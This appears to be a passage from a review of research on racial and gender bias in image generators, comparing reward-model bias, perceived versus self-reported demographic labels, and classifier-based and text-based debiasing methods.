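Many developers also tune generators with reward models, which score how attractive a picture is or how well it fits its prompt. A reward model has no list of races or genders, but it can still score certain faces higher. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several widely used reward models for this bias.

An image generator makes each picture from noise. For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", researchers searched for noise that produced a person from a particular group, such as an Asian woman. They then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward, keeping the prompt and the generator unchanged. If the reward depended only on image quality, the picture should have improved and the doctor should have remained an Asian woman.

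Instead, many of the people in the images changed race. The table shows the share of images of non-White people that became images of White people, averaged over three generators.

| Reward model | Share that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who were White at the start almost always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of women into men, and CLIP more than 26%. PickScore, another reward model, tended to sexualise people, raising the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

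To find the cause, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the reward models tended to score men higher in jobs that mostly men do and women higher in jobs that mostly women do. They also scored men higher in a good number of jobs that mostly women do, but the reverse did not happen.

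The race percentages are somewhat uncertain because a CLIP-based classifier assigned the labels. The researchers built its categories from portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, which avoids relying on strangers' labels. But CLIP was also one of the reward models, and HPS is a modified version of CLIP, so some of the adjusted images might have moved towards "White" by CLIP's measure without looking White to a viewer. The published examples do show visible changes, and the matched pictures, which involved no adjustment of the noise, support the same conclusion.

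The experiment changed only the noise, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer retrains a generator with these rewards. However, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues found that skin tones became less varied after training on ImageReward alone, which suggests that retraining may have a similar effect.

### People with atypical features

Shen and colleagues warn that face classifiers may marginalise people with atypical features and may overlook characteristics outside the face. The reward for certainty strengthens the first concern, because it favours more typical features even in women whom the classifier already recognises as women.

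One alternative they consider is to use the generator's own understanding of each group. They doubt that this would be any freer of stereotypes, and they see no fully satisfactory solution. AlDahoul and colleagues found that SDXL drew bearded, brown-skinned men when asked for Middle Eastern men, which gives some support to that doubt. Nothing in those pictures would lead a generator trained on them to draw clean-shaven Middle Eastern men more often. Photographs of real people used to train a classifier at least include some clean-shaven Middle Eastern men.

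Neither approach has a clear advantage on current evidence, because comparing them would require measurements that Shen and colleagues did not make. A researcher could generate several hundred images of each group before and after retraining, then use a face-recognition network that played no part in the training to measure whether the faces had become more uniform. People could label the same images without seeing the classifier's labels, which would show how often the classifier assigned a face to a group when people did not. The researcher would also need to record specific features, such as short hair on women or darker skin among Latino people, to find out which kinds of faces had disappeared, because an average similarity score can stay the same while one kind of face replaces another.

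## Perceived and self-identified attributes

Almost every label used to train a debiasing classifier records how a person looks to somebody else. Researchers disagree about how much this matters when the person in the generated image doesn't exist.

Girrbach and colleagues, who labelled gender in millions of generated images, consider perceived labels "more acceptable" there than in photographs because no real person can be misidentified. Their claim is limited to harm, but it also supports using perceived labels to measure bias. If the complaint about a generator is that people who ask for surgeons see only men, a count of perceived men and women measures the problem directly, because a generated surgeon has no self-identified gender that the labels could get wrong.

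The main objection is that the classifier learned from the faces of real people, whom strangers may have mislabelled. If two of three crowd workers take a Latina for White, her face becomes an example of a White face, and the Latino category loses an example. If this happens to many light-skinned Latino people, the Latino category will mostly contain people who look Latino to strangers, and a generator trained with it will learn to draw those people. The objection assumes only that the faces drawn for a group should vary as much as the group's real members do, not that a generated person has an identity.

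The strength of the two arguments depends on the prompt. For "a photo of a doctor", viewers can infer the doctor's identity only from appearance. For "a photo of a Latina doctor", the prompt states the identity, and the relevant test is whether the model can depict the full range of women it describes. Retraining a model on prompts of the first kind may also change its response to the second. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often strangers misidentify members of each group.

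### How often observers and self-reports differ

*Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* uses medical records from the US Veterans Affairs system to compare the race that observers recorded for about 966,000 people with the race those people reported themselves.

| Group | People reporting this group whom observers also put in it | People put in this group by observers who also reported it |
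|---|---|---|
| White | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| African American | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Hispanic | 86.0% | 78.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.3% | 86.8% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 31.8% | 48.4% |

The row for Asian people and Pacific Islanders shows the problem most clearly. Of the 13,025 people who reported belonging to this group, observers put only 4,592 in it. But when observers did use the label, they were usually right. A classifier trained on labels like these would get fairly clean examples of the group, but those examples would leave out almost two thirds of its members. The classifier would also look accurate on a test set labelled the same way.

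Clerical mistakes probably account for some of the mismatches in these administrative records, and the observers weren't judging photographs, so the rates for debiasing datasets could be quite different. FairFace, for example, has no self-reports to compare with its labels.

Other surveys ask people how strangers usually classify them. *Socially-assigned race and health*, a review of such studies, reports that the answer matched the person's own identity for 98.4% of White and 96.3% of Black Americans, but only 63.0% of Latino Americans. Another 26.8% of Latino respondents said others took them for White, and 3.5% for Black. Among American Indians, 47.6% said others took them for White. The review also reports that 35.1% of Pacific Islanders were taken for White, but *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* gives 35% as the share whose own identity matched how others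 classified them, so one of the reviews may have misread the result.

*Investigating the Relationship between Socially-Assigned Ethnicity, Racial Discrimination and Health Advantage* reports a similar pattern in a survey of 12,488 people in New Zealand. The ethnicity respondents gave for themselves matched the one they said others assigned them for 97.6% of people who identified only as European, 92.7% of those who identified only as Asian, 79.9% of Māori and 70.7% of Pacific peoples. In both countries, the match was closest for the largest group. However, respondents reported what they believed strangers thought, and those strangers may have heard their names and voices as well as seen their faces.

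The gap also affects targets taken from official statistics, because census figures rest largely on what people say about themselves, while a classifier counts people by perceived race. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in an occupation call themselves Latino. If strangers recognise 63% of them as Latino, about 13 of the 100 look Latino to others, ignoring people from other groups who are mistaken for Latino. A developer who trains a generator until the classifier counts 20 Latino people in every 100 will get about 60% more Latino-looking people than a real group of these workers would contain, though the developer may find that acceptable.

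### People of mixed heritage

Perception and identity differ most for people who belong to more than one group. In the New Zealand survey, 47.0% of those who identified as both Māori and European said that others usually saw them as European only, 32.4% as Māori only, and just 15.2% as both.

Experiments with photographs give similar results. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, report that in their earlier work as few as 20% of raters categorised some biracial faces as biracial, and they consider an average of 60% fairly high. They also warn that an even split between "Black" and "White" does not mean a face looks mixed to everyone, since half the raters might always see a Black person and the other half always a White one.

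Observers may even choose a group that neither parent belongs to. Ma and colleagues describe experiments in which people viewed digital blends of a Black and a White face and labelled those near the middle Hispanic more often than Black or White. Later experiments found the same effect with photographs of real people. If a classifier labels faces the same way, a generator could raise its measured count of Latino or Middle Eastern people by blending Black and White features. No debiasing experiment described above tested for this.

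Self-reports avoid the errors strangers make, but they aren't a fixed standard either. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that multiracial people may change how they identify over time. Self-reports also depend on which answers are available. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011) describes a comparison of Social Security records with a Medicare survey. Both recorded what people said about themselves, but they used different categories. The Social Security records identified over 95% of the people who called themselves White or Black in the survey, but only 54.0% of Asian, 35.7% of Hispanic and 20.6% of Native American respondents.

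### Self-assessed and computed skin tone

Skin tone seems easier to check because a camera can measure colour. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (Marquez-Balduque, Rodríguez-Pardo and Lopez-Moreno, 2026), a paper on drawing realistic skin in computer games, compares self-reported and measured skin tone as a side result. Forty-five people placed themselves on the Monk scale, and a calibrated camera photographed patches of their faces in a darkened room. A program then averaged the skin colour and chose the closest of ten evenly lit reference tones.

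The two sets of answers differed systematically. Marquez-Balduque and colleagues attribute this to biases in how people perceive their own skin and to the lack of calibrated lighting in the original scale. They present the results as a matrix and don't state an overall rate of agreement. Most participants had tones 3 to 6, so the comparison provides little evidence about very light or very dark skin.

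They call the computed tone "objective", but it isn't clear that the program was right whenever it disagreed with a participant. Controlled light removes one source of error, but Schumann and colleagues had already found that matching skin to the nearest Monk colour was unreliable. The experiment shows that self-assessed and computed tones are not interchangeable, but not which is the better target for a generator.

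### Validating perceived labels in LAION-400M

Researchers can validate a label meant to record perception by comparing it with other people's perceptions. The largest example is the set of labels that Girrbach and colleagues made for the web collection LAION-400M, using a classifier that learned from agreement among observers.

A detection program drew boxes around 277 million people. Girrbach and colleagues removed boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. This left about 200 million boxes. To train a classifier, they then took example labels from three models that answer questions about pictures.

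For gender, the three models labelled 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues selected 100,000 of these, nearly all with unanimous labels, and trained a smaller classifier on 80% of them. It was 97.2% accurate on boxes held back for testing, and 95% and 90% accurate on two datasets labelled by people. The researchers inspected cases in the second dataset where the classifier disagreed with the human labels, and judged that some of those labels were probably wrong. Both the labels and the researchers' judgements were observers' impressions, since nobody had asked the people in the pictures their gender.

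For race, they used seven groups similar to FairFace's. To find enough examples of each, they searched the captions for related countries and terms, then had the three models label a million images per group. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group its caption suggested. From these they took 25,000 boxes per group and added 25,000 that all three models had labeled unclear. The classifier was 87.4% accurate on test boxes selected in the same way.

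This filter produces clean labels, but it can remove the very people the objection concerns. Suppose a caption describes a Mexican actress and the models label her White. The procedure discards her picture, even though the caption may be better evidence of her background than her face is. The Hispanic category keeps the people whose appearance leads the models to a label that matches the caption. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that their categories contain people whose visual features observers consistently associate with a group, and that these people might identify differently.

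To validate the labels, they compared them with those that two people gave to 648 of the images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images that get the same label from both observers and p_e is the share expected by chance. If the observers used the eight labels about equally often, p_e is 0.125. The kappas for race, 0.654 between the two people and 0.638 between a person and the classifier, then correspond to the same label for about 70% and 68% of the images.

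The classifier can therefore stand in for a person nearly as well as another person could. People and the classifier both had trouble distinguishing White, Latino and Middle Eastern faces from one another, and East Asian faces from Southeast Asian ones. The agreement is probably higher than it would be for a random sample, because Girrbach and colleagues chose the 648 images based on the classifier's labels.

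The rate at which observers disagree sets a minimum for their error rates but no maximum. If two observers label 30% of the images differently and each person pictured has one correct label, at least one observer must be wrong on each of those images, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and average at least 15%. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. If all observers labeled the same third of Latino people as White, they would agree perfectly and a classifier could learn to match them perfectly, but a third of the group would still be in the wrong category.

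Agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated people, because the models probably learned from overlapping web data. Girrbach and colleagues themselves warn that automatic labelling may make one set of social norms look like objective fact on a very large scale.

The scheme used to label LAION-400M improves on FairFace by including an "unclear" category for race, whereas FairFace assigns a race to every face it keeps. More than half of the LAION-400M bounding boxes are labelled "unclear" for race, often because too little of the person is visible. A debiasing method could use such a category to leave ambiguous faces unclassified instead of forcing them into a group.

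### Whose perception counts

If developers should balance perceived attributes, they have to decide whose perceptions to use, because the labels annotators assign depend partly on their own race and country.

The observers in a study are rarely typical of the people who will look at the images. Edgar and colleagues had eight observers judge the race of 1,919 orthodontic patients in New Mexico from their names, addresses and photographs. Seven observers identified as European American and the eighth as both African American and European American. The observers agreed well on which patients were African American or European American, and less well on which were Asian, Hispanic or Native American. When at least one observer chose more than one race for a patient, agreement fell to 66% overall.

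The observers also recorded which clues they had used. They agreed most often on the importance of the name, especially for Asian and Hispanic patients. They tended to agree that skin colour was important only when they also agreed that the patient was European American, evidently because they associated light skin with one group and darker skin with several. A face classifier isn't given names, so it lacks the clue they relied on most for some of the groups that are hardest to recognise.

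A person's circumstances can also change how others perceive their race. Edgar and colleagues cite a comparison of the race recorded by medical examiners with the race given by the next of kin. The odds that an examiner would classify someone as Native American were 2.9 times higher if the person had died of cirrhosis, and the odds that an examiner would classify someone as African American were 2.4 times higher if the person was a homicide victim. Similarly, a surgeon's gown or a prison uniform might influence how annotators classify a generated person. Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their classifier only the cropped face.

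Researchers can't rely on asking annotators whether such influences affected them. In *Skin Deep* (2023), a study of skin-tone labelling, annotators were more likely to reject the statement that they had considered race or ethnicity than the other statements in the survey. They may have been right, but people can be influenced without noticing. The annotators' self-reported skin tones varied but leaned towards the lighter end of both scales used, so the study would also be a poor guide to how darker-skinned annotators see faces.

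*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) cites FairFace as an example of a dataset whose labels record race as annotators perceive it. It finds that the documentation of face datasets hardly ever explains how their race and gender categories were chosen, and argues that this gives a false impression of objectivity.

No observer can neutrally decide which group a face appears to belong to. For a generator used mainly in one country, annotators from that country could at least represent its audience. A generator used worldwide has no single audience, and a face seen as Latino in one place may not be seen that way in another. People from the group being depicted could also judge whether the faces cover the range they know. Wan and colleagues recommend involving affected communities and point out that diverse images don't guarantee that people feel represented.

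### Gender presentation and skin tone instead of gender and race

Wan and colleagues also want researchers to change their terms. They argue that race and ethnicity "can never be inferred from images", so they use "gender presentation", "skintone" and "geo-cultural" for the three kinds of bias in their survey. The last includes a model's tendency to draw Western settings by default.

A face contains no record of a person's ancestry, community or sense of self. Even so, American surveys and medical records show that observers' guesses match the self-reports of most Black and White people, although those observers often had more information than a photograph. The same method of guessing can be right for 94% of one group and wrong for two thirds of another.

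"Gender presentation" is a useful correction because a sentence such as "Half of the generated doctors present as women" describes only the picture. "Skin tone" works less well as a replacement for race, because many classifiers don't measure it. The survey lists the work of Shen and colleagues under skin-tone bias but notes that they trained a race classifier. Calling that classifier's output "skin tone" would avoid a doubtful claim about identity but make an inaccurate one about colour. "Perceived race", the term Girrbach and colleagues use, is more accurate for such labels.

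### Datasets with self-reported attributes

Some datasets use labels provided by the people pictured. Meta's Casual Conversations v2 (2023) contains 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants from seven countries, who stated their own age and gender. It does not include self-reported race, and annotators labeled skin tone. Meta released the videos for testing trained models.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (2025), has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their images. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, among other details. Sony offers the dataset for evaluating and mitigating bias, not as general training data. A developer who wanted to use it for an attribute classifier would have to check whether training one qualifies as mitigation under the licence. If a participant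 later withdrew a photograph, deleting it wouldn't remove what the classifier had already learned from it.

The Chicago Face Database is older and smaller. It began with portraits of people who identified with a single race and grew to 597 people in four groups: Asian, Black, Latino and White. Ma and colleagues added 88 multiracial people, along with their self-reported ancestry and other people's ratings of their faces. Researchers can download the database for free. Because it is small, it is better suited to testing a classifier than to training one.

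None of the retraining studies described above reports using a classifier trained on self-reported labels. Abdel Magid and colleagues came closest, with categories built from portraits with self-identified labels, but they used those categories to audit reward models. A useful first step would be to run existing classifiers on FHIBE or the Chicago portraits and check which members of each group they miss.

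Training on self-reports would solve only part of the problem. Suppose that, of 100 people with a similar appearance, 80 call themselves White and 20 Latino. A classifier can't tell the two groups apart from their faces alone, so the best possible one returns 0.8 for White and 0.2 for Latino for each person. If a program assigns each face to its most likely group, it counts 100 White people and no Latino people. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct 80 and 20, provided the dataset has the same mix of people as the population of interest. But if a generated face with this appearance were given a Latino target, the distributional alignment loss would still push it to look more typically Latino, even though 20 of the 100 real people who look like it call themselves Latino.

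## Methods that do without a trained attribute classifier

Some researchers debias generators without training an attribute classifier. They describe each group in words, supply example pictures of it, or have a program sort the generator's output into clusters. These methods don't require anyone to label thousands of faces, but which faces belong to a group still depends on things such as the captions people wrote for pictures on the web or one developer's choice of examples. Most of these researchers also use a face classifier, because they need one to measure whether each group's share of the images has changed.

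### Adjusting the text side of the model

Fair Mapping leaves Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged. According to *LightFair* (2025), which presents a later method, Fair Mapping trains a small extra layer that shifts the numbers representing a prompt into a "debiased space". A separate detector checks each prompt to determine whether to apply the layer. A developer defines the demographic groups by adding attribute words, such as "male" and "female", to a prompt.

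*LightFair* also uses attribute words, but it changes the weights of the text encoder. It starts from a bias in CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts. In CLIP's shared space for text and images, the prompt for a CEO lies closer to the average image of a male CEO than to that of a female CEO, and the reverse is true for a nurse. Across 80 occupations with 500 images each, the larger the difference between the two distances, the more the images tended to be skewed toward one gender.

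Training therefore tries to make the distances equal. For "doctor", the current model draws 50 images each of male and female doctors. The program plays down the backgrounds, converts the images into CLIP's numbers and averages them for each group. It then calculates how similar the plain prompt is to each average and penalises the spread:

ℓ = √[(1/K) Σₖ (sₖ − s̄)²]

where K is the number of groups, sₖ is the similarity to group k and s̄ is the mean similarity. If the prompt has a similarity of 0.26 to the male average and 0.22 to the female one, the loss is 0.02. Two further terms keep image quality similar across groups and keep the prompt close to the pictures it describes. When the finished model draws a picture, the original text encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising steps and the retrained one guides the rest, because switching earlier added stray objects to the images.

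The paper offers a proof that equal distances give equal chances of drawing each group. But the proof largely assumes what it sets out to prove, because its premise is that a group's chance depends only on its distance from the prompt. It also leaves out the noise-predicting network, although the paper finds that this network amplifies the text encoder's bias.

The experiments provide better evidence. The researchers generated 100 images for each of six occupations, repeated this five times, and measured the average difference in share between groups, as Shen and colleagues did. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

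| Method | What training changes | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | nothing | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Fair Mapping | an added layer | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| ITI-GEN | prompt tokens | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Shen and colleagues | the generator, with a classifier | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| *LightFair* | the text encoder | 0.30 | 0.18 |

For gender, the drop from 0.73 to 0.30 means the larger group's share fell from about 87% to 65%. For race, the researchers used only the categories White, Black and Asian. If one group was dominant and the other two were equally common, the dominant group's share fell from 87% to 51%.

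The Fair Mapping figures come from a reimplementation, since its developers had not released official code. The lead over Shen and colleagues is about as large as the variation between repeats for gender, and smaller than that variation for race, so attribute words seem to have worked about as well as a trained classifier on these prompts. The effect was weaker in other tests, where the gender gap fell only from 0.61 to 0.48 on 30 captions from the web, and from 0.33 to 0.29 in a version of Stable Diffusion with a newer type of noise-predicting network.

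*FairGen* learns a direction in the generator's internal signals for each category. It trains an add-on module, called an adapter, for every category, which takes up to half an hour, and activates only the relevant adapters when the generator makes an image. Its developers say this avoids retraining, but d'Audiffret and colleagues class it among the methods that retrain the generator. The original weights are unchanged, but the adapters are trained weights that alter the output, much like the added weights that Shen and colleagues train.

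In a test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the developers generated 100 images for each of 100 occupations. The distance from equal shares was 0.041 when they balanced gender alone, which corresponds to a split of about 53% to 47% on the usual definition. It was 0.045 when they balanced gender, race, age and body type together. The body type categories were thin, medium and obese. FairFace has no body type label, but a developer can add an attribute to this method by describing it. To score the result, a person or a model still has to decide which of the generated people count as "medium".

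### Turning sentences into a direction

D'Audiffret and colleagues steer each batch of images without changing the generator's weights. They define the groups with sentences, which SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, converts into numbers. For example, a user might want half of the doctors in a batch to be women.

1. The user writes "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". The program converts both sentences into numbers, subtracts one from the other and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction Δ that points from "man" to "woman".
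2. SigLIP 2 can't read an unfinished, noisy picture reliably. A small network, also called an adapter, therefore looks at the generator's internal signals and predicts the numbers mᵢ that SigLIP 2 would give the finished picture i.
3. The program calculates a score aᵢ = ⟨mᵢ, Δ⟩, which is higher the further the picture lies towards "woman".
4. It ranks the batch by this score. With four images that score 0.01, −0.02, −0.05 and −0.09, the first two get the target "woman" and the last two "man".
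5. It adjusts the generator's current estimate D(xᵢ) of each finished picture:

D̃(xᵢ) = D(xᵢ) + w · σ² · sᵢ · ∇aᵢ

Here sᵢ is +1 for "woman" and −1 for "man", σ is the amount of noise left in the picture, and w sets the strength of the push. The gradient ∇aᵢ gives the changes to the picture that would raise its score. The program repeats the ranking at every guided step, so the target for a picture near the middle of the ranking can still change.

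When there are more than two groups, the program measures each direction from a neutral sentence, "a photo of a person". It then chooses the assignment with the highest total score among those that give every group exactly its quota.

Like the matching of Shen and colleagues, the ranking pushes the faces that are easiest to change. But Shen and colleagues leave out images whose target is uncertain, while this method pushes every image toward a target, including an androgynous face in the middle of the ranking.

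The adapter needs training only once for each generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, d'Audiffret and colleagues trained it in 11 hours on one graphics processor, using 50,000 of the generator's own images. The prompts for those images mentioned a person or one of four occupations, but no gender, race or age. The wording of the sentences seems to matter little, since five pairs, such as "lady" and "gentleman", all turned the same two of six portraits into men. The test is small, and because all five pairs rely on the same encoder, it doesn't show that SigLIP 2 represents women well.

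The main test used 500 generated faces each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. The distance from equal shares fell from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. For gender, the average of 0.200 is equivalent to a split of 64% to 36%, but the results differed widely between occupations. Doctors were almost evenly split, while nurses were still 71% women and receptionists 77%.

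D'Audiffret and colleagues explain this by citing an earlier count in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated only women as nurses and almost only women as receptionists. Steering mostly shifts a generator towards pictures it already tends to produce, so it does not work well for generating male nurses. On the same test, the published distances for Shen and colleagues' retrained model are 0.050 for gender and 0.198 for race. The gender figure supports the explanation. Using sentences therefore worked as well as using a trained classifier for race, but not for gender.

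### Example pictures and unnamed clusters

ITI-GEN learns prompt tokens that make the generator's output resemble reference pictures of each group. *FairGen* describes ITI-GEN's main advantage as handling attributes that are hard to describe in words, such as fine differences in skin tone. A developer who can't easily describe a tone between two swatches on the Monk scale can use photographs of it as references.

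If the developer takes those photographs from FairFace, the crowd workers' labels define the groups, just as they would for a classifier. If the developer picks them by eye, one person's perception replaces three annotators' votes. Critics can at least inspect the reference photographs, which is hardly possible with the captions CLIP was trained on. In the comparison above, ITI-GEN changed the original images more than any other method tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

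Score Guidance, a steering method, can define a group with only a few pictures. D'Audiffret and colleagues tested it on a generator of celebrity portraits, using eight examples per group. The larger gender's share fell from 68% to almost exactly half, though image quality worsened by their measure. With so few examples, a chance feature of the selection could influence every image. If seven of the eight women had long hair, for instance, the method would have little basis for separating long hair from gender.

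The self-debiasing method of Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2026) goes furthest in avoiding definitions of groups. According to d'Audiffret and colleagues, it trains a small network for each prompt, uses that network to sort the generator's pictures into clusters, and steers each batch towards clusters of equal size. It does this without changing the generator's weights or having anyone name a group.

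The clusters can change from prompt to prompt, so those for "doctor" may divide men from women while those for "nurse" divide portraits from hospital scenes. The method also finds clusters only among images the generator already produces. If the generator draws every nurse as a woman, no cluster of male nurses can form, and the method could balance its clusters perfectly without adding any men. These are inferences from how the method works, and d'Audiffret and colleagues don't include the method in their numerical comparisons.

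### The return of classifiers in evaluation

Labelled faces come back when researchers measure the results.

| Method | What defines the groups | What scores the result | Categories scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LightFair*, and its tests of Fair Mapping and ITI-GEN | attribute words or reference pictures | gender and race classifiers credited to FaceNet | male, female; White, Black, Asian |
| *FairGen* | text | a classifier trained on CelebA for gender and one trained on FairFace for race | male, female; four merged race groups |
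| d'Audiffret and colleagues, job prompts | sentences | FairFace | two genders, three age bands, four race groups |
| d'Audiffret and colleagues, celebrity portraits | sentences | a classifier trained on CelebA-HQ for gender, FairFace for race | male, female; White, Black |

FaceNet is a network for recognising individuals, and *LightFair* doesn't name the labelled photographs used for its gender and race classifiers. Readers therefore can't tell whose judgements its scores reflect.

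When FairFace is used only to score a text-based method, it gives better evidence of a change in the mix of races than a classifier that also guided the training. SigLIP 2 learned from captions and FairFace from crowd workers' votes, so the two are less likely to share errors that would hide a shift in the proportions.

FairFace's categories can still shape a method that doesn't use its labels. D'Audiffret and colleagues could have written a sentence for any group, but for the job prompts they wrote four, for white, black, Asian and Indian people, to match the groups in an existing test based on FairFace. They wrote none for Latino or Middle Eastern people.

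The race score also appears to count any probability given to "Latino" or "Middle Eastern" as a shortfall, because the researchers add up FairFace's probabilities for the other four groups without rescaling them. If the classifier gave those two groups a fifth of the total and the other four had equal shares, the distance would be 0.10 instead of 0. At two fifths, it would be 0.20, about the same as the reported 0.195. This could explain part of the remaining distance, but the published scores aren't broken down by group.

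For age, the meaning of "young" can differ between the sentence used to steer the images and the classifier used to test them. D'Audiffret and colleagues steer some faces towards "a photo of a young person" and expect most of the resulting people to look to be in their twenties. FairFace's youngest band in this test covers ages 0 to 19, so a picture that fits the sentence can count as a failure. *LightFair* sets the cutoff for "young" at 39. A generator could therefore do well on one of these tests and badly on the other with the same faces.

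Classifier scores also influence the methods before the final test. *LightFair* compares values for settings such as loss weights and the number of training rounds, and recommends values based on their effect on measured bias. For one of their settings on celebrity portraits, d'Audiffret and colleagues adjusted the steering strength until the measured imbalance was close to that of a competing method. Labels have far less influence here than in a training loss, since choosing among a few settings can't train a generator to fool the classifier. Still, although these methods calculate their adjustments without labels, their developers used labels to arrive at the final version.

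D'Audiffret and colleagues used CLEAM, the method of Teo and colleagues, to correct the gender and eyeglasses counts on the celebrity portraits for classifier errors. They couldn't correct the race counts because CelebA-HQ has no race labels from which to calculate FairFace's error rates. They suggest that future methods apply the correction during steering, so that steering targets the true share rather than the counted one.

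People can evaluate the images without a classifier. *LightFair* reports a study in which 30 participants rated the fairness of images from five models on a five-point scale.

| Method | Gender gap according to the classifier | Fairness according to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| Fair Mapping | 0.46 | 3.8 |
| Parihar and colleagues | 0.41 | 3.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 3.2 |
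| *LightFair* | 0.30 | 4.3 |

The classifier and the participants rank the same models best and worst, but they put the three in between in opposite orders. The gaps of those three are close enough that chance could have affected their order. Participants may also have considered more than the number of men and women when they judged fairness. Agreement among participants was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the ratings only weakly support the paper's conclusion that viewers clearly perceive the improvement.

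### What a description inherits

A written description carries over the associations that an encoder learned from web captions, as D'Audiffret and colleagues acknowledge for SigLIP 2. These associations could also explain why their steering towards eyeglasses shifted the gender balance.

*LightFair* depends on associations learned by both CLIP and Stable Diffusion. It uses CLIP both to detect that "CEO" lies too close to men and to measure the correction. It finds the centre of each group from pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, which reflect what that model has learned to draw for prompts such as "a female doctor". If nearly all the women in those pictures have long hair and smooth skin, their average represents that kind of woman. Training towards the average of such pictures, or of the bearded Middle Eastern men that SDXL drew for AlDahoul and colleagues, could make a group appear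 more often without making it more varied.

A method that uses two attribute words can leave out the same people as one that uses a two-category classifier. To check that debiasing did not produce "neutral" faces, *LightFair* counted the images of doctors that a classifier rated between 45% and 55% male. It found 6 in 100 before training and 5 in 100 afterwards, and treated the low number as a good result. It may not be a good result for a viewer who would like some doctors to look androgynous. The paper acknowledges that its approach has limits for non-binary people and people of mixed heritage.

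The argument for text is that a user can name a group that no dataset labels. D'Audiffret and colleagues steered a generator towards women with red hair, a hair colour that CelebA-HQ does not label. They also asked for dark-skinned women with sunglasses using one pair of sentences, and all eight images in their published sample showed both dark skin and sunglasses. With a classifier, a developer would first have had to find or make labels for each trait. A developer could also write "a photo of a Pacific Islander" to name a group that FairFace dropped for lack of photographs.

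Red hair and sunglasses are easy to check because anyone can see them in the picture. If the encoder associated "Pacific Islander" with grass skirts, steering would produce more grass skirts, and a developer could not use FairFace to count how many of the people looked Samoan. The developer would have to ask people who know the group. Text therefore makes it easy to add a neglected group to the target, but the developer can't rely on the usual classifiers to check whether the generator depicts that group well.

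### Letting users declare the target

If a few sentences are enough to define the groups, the person requesting the pictures can choose the groups. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) takes up this idea by letting users declare targets, which makes the choice of categories and shares explicit. In most of the experiments described so far, the categories came from a dataset's labels and the shares were equal by default.

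The method of d'Audiffret and colleagues lets a user specify any shares along with the sentences. For a batch of 100 nurses, a user could ask for 88 women and 12 men, and the program would assign exactly that many targets to each group. The finished images might not match those numbers, as the experiment with nurses showed, and the researchers tested only equal shares.

*LightFair* can aim for unequal shares by multiplying each group's similarity by a factor γ. Stable Diffusion originally drew about nine male doctors for every female one, and the researchers aimed for male-to-female ratios of 7:3 and 3:7. But the formula does not show which γ produces, for example, 70% men. A developer has to try a value, count the men in the pictures and adjust it, so even a declared target can require a classifier or a human annotator before training is finished.

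Declaring a target doesn't make it fair. D'Audiffret and colleagues warn that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. But a declared target is specific enough to dispute. "Racially balanced" can mean three groups or seven, whereas a request for a quarter each of White, Black, Asian and Indian people visibly leaves out everyone else.

To be useful, a declaration would also have to state which prompts it covers and who judges the result. Others can test a target such as "half of the people in pictures of doctors should look like women to viewers in Brazil" by asking Brazilians. If the declaration said only "half women", the developer's choice of classifier would determine whether the target was met. Many users would probably declare nothing and accept the default, so the developer would still choose the categories and shares for most of the pictures people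 see.
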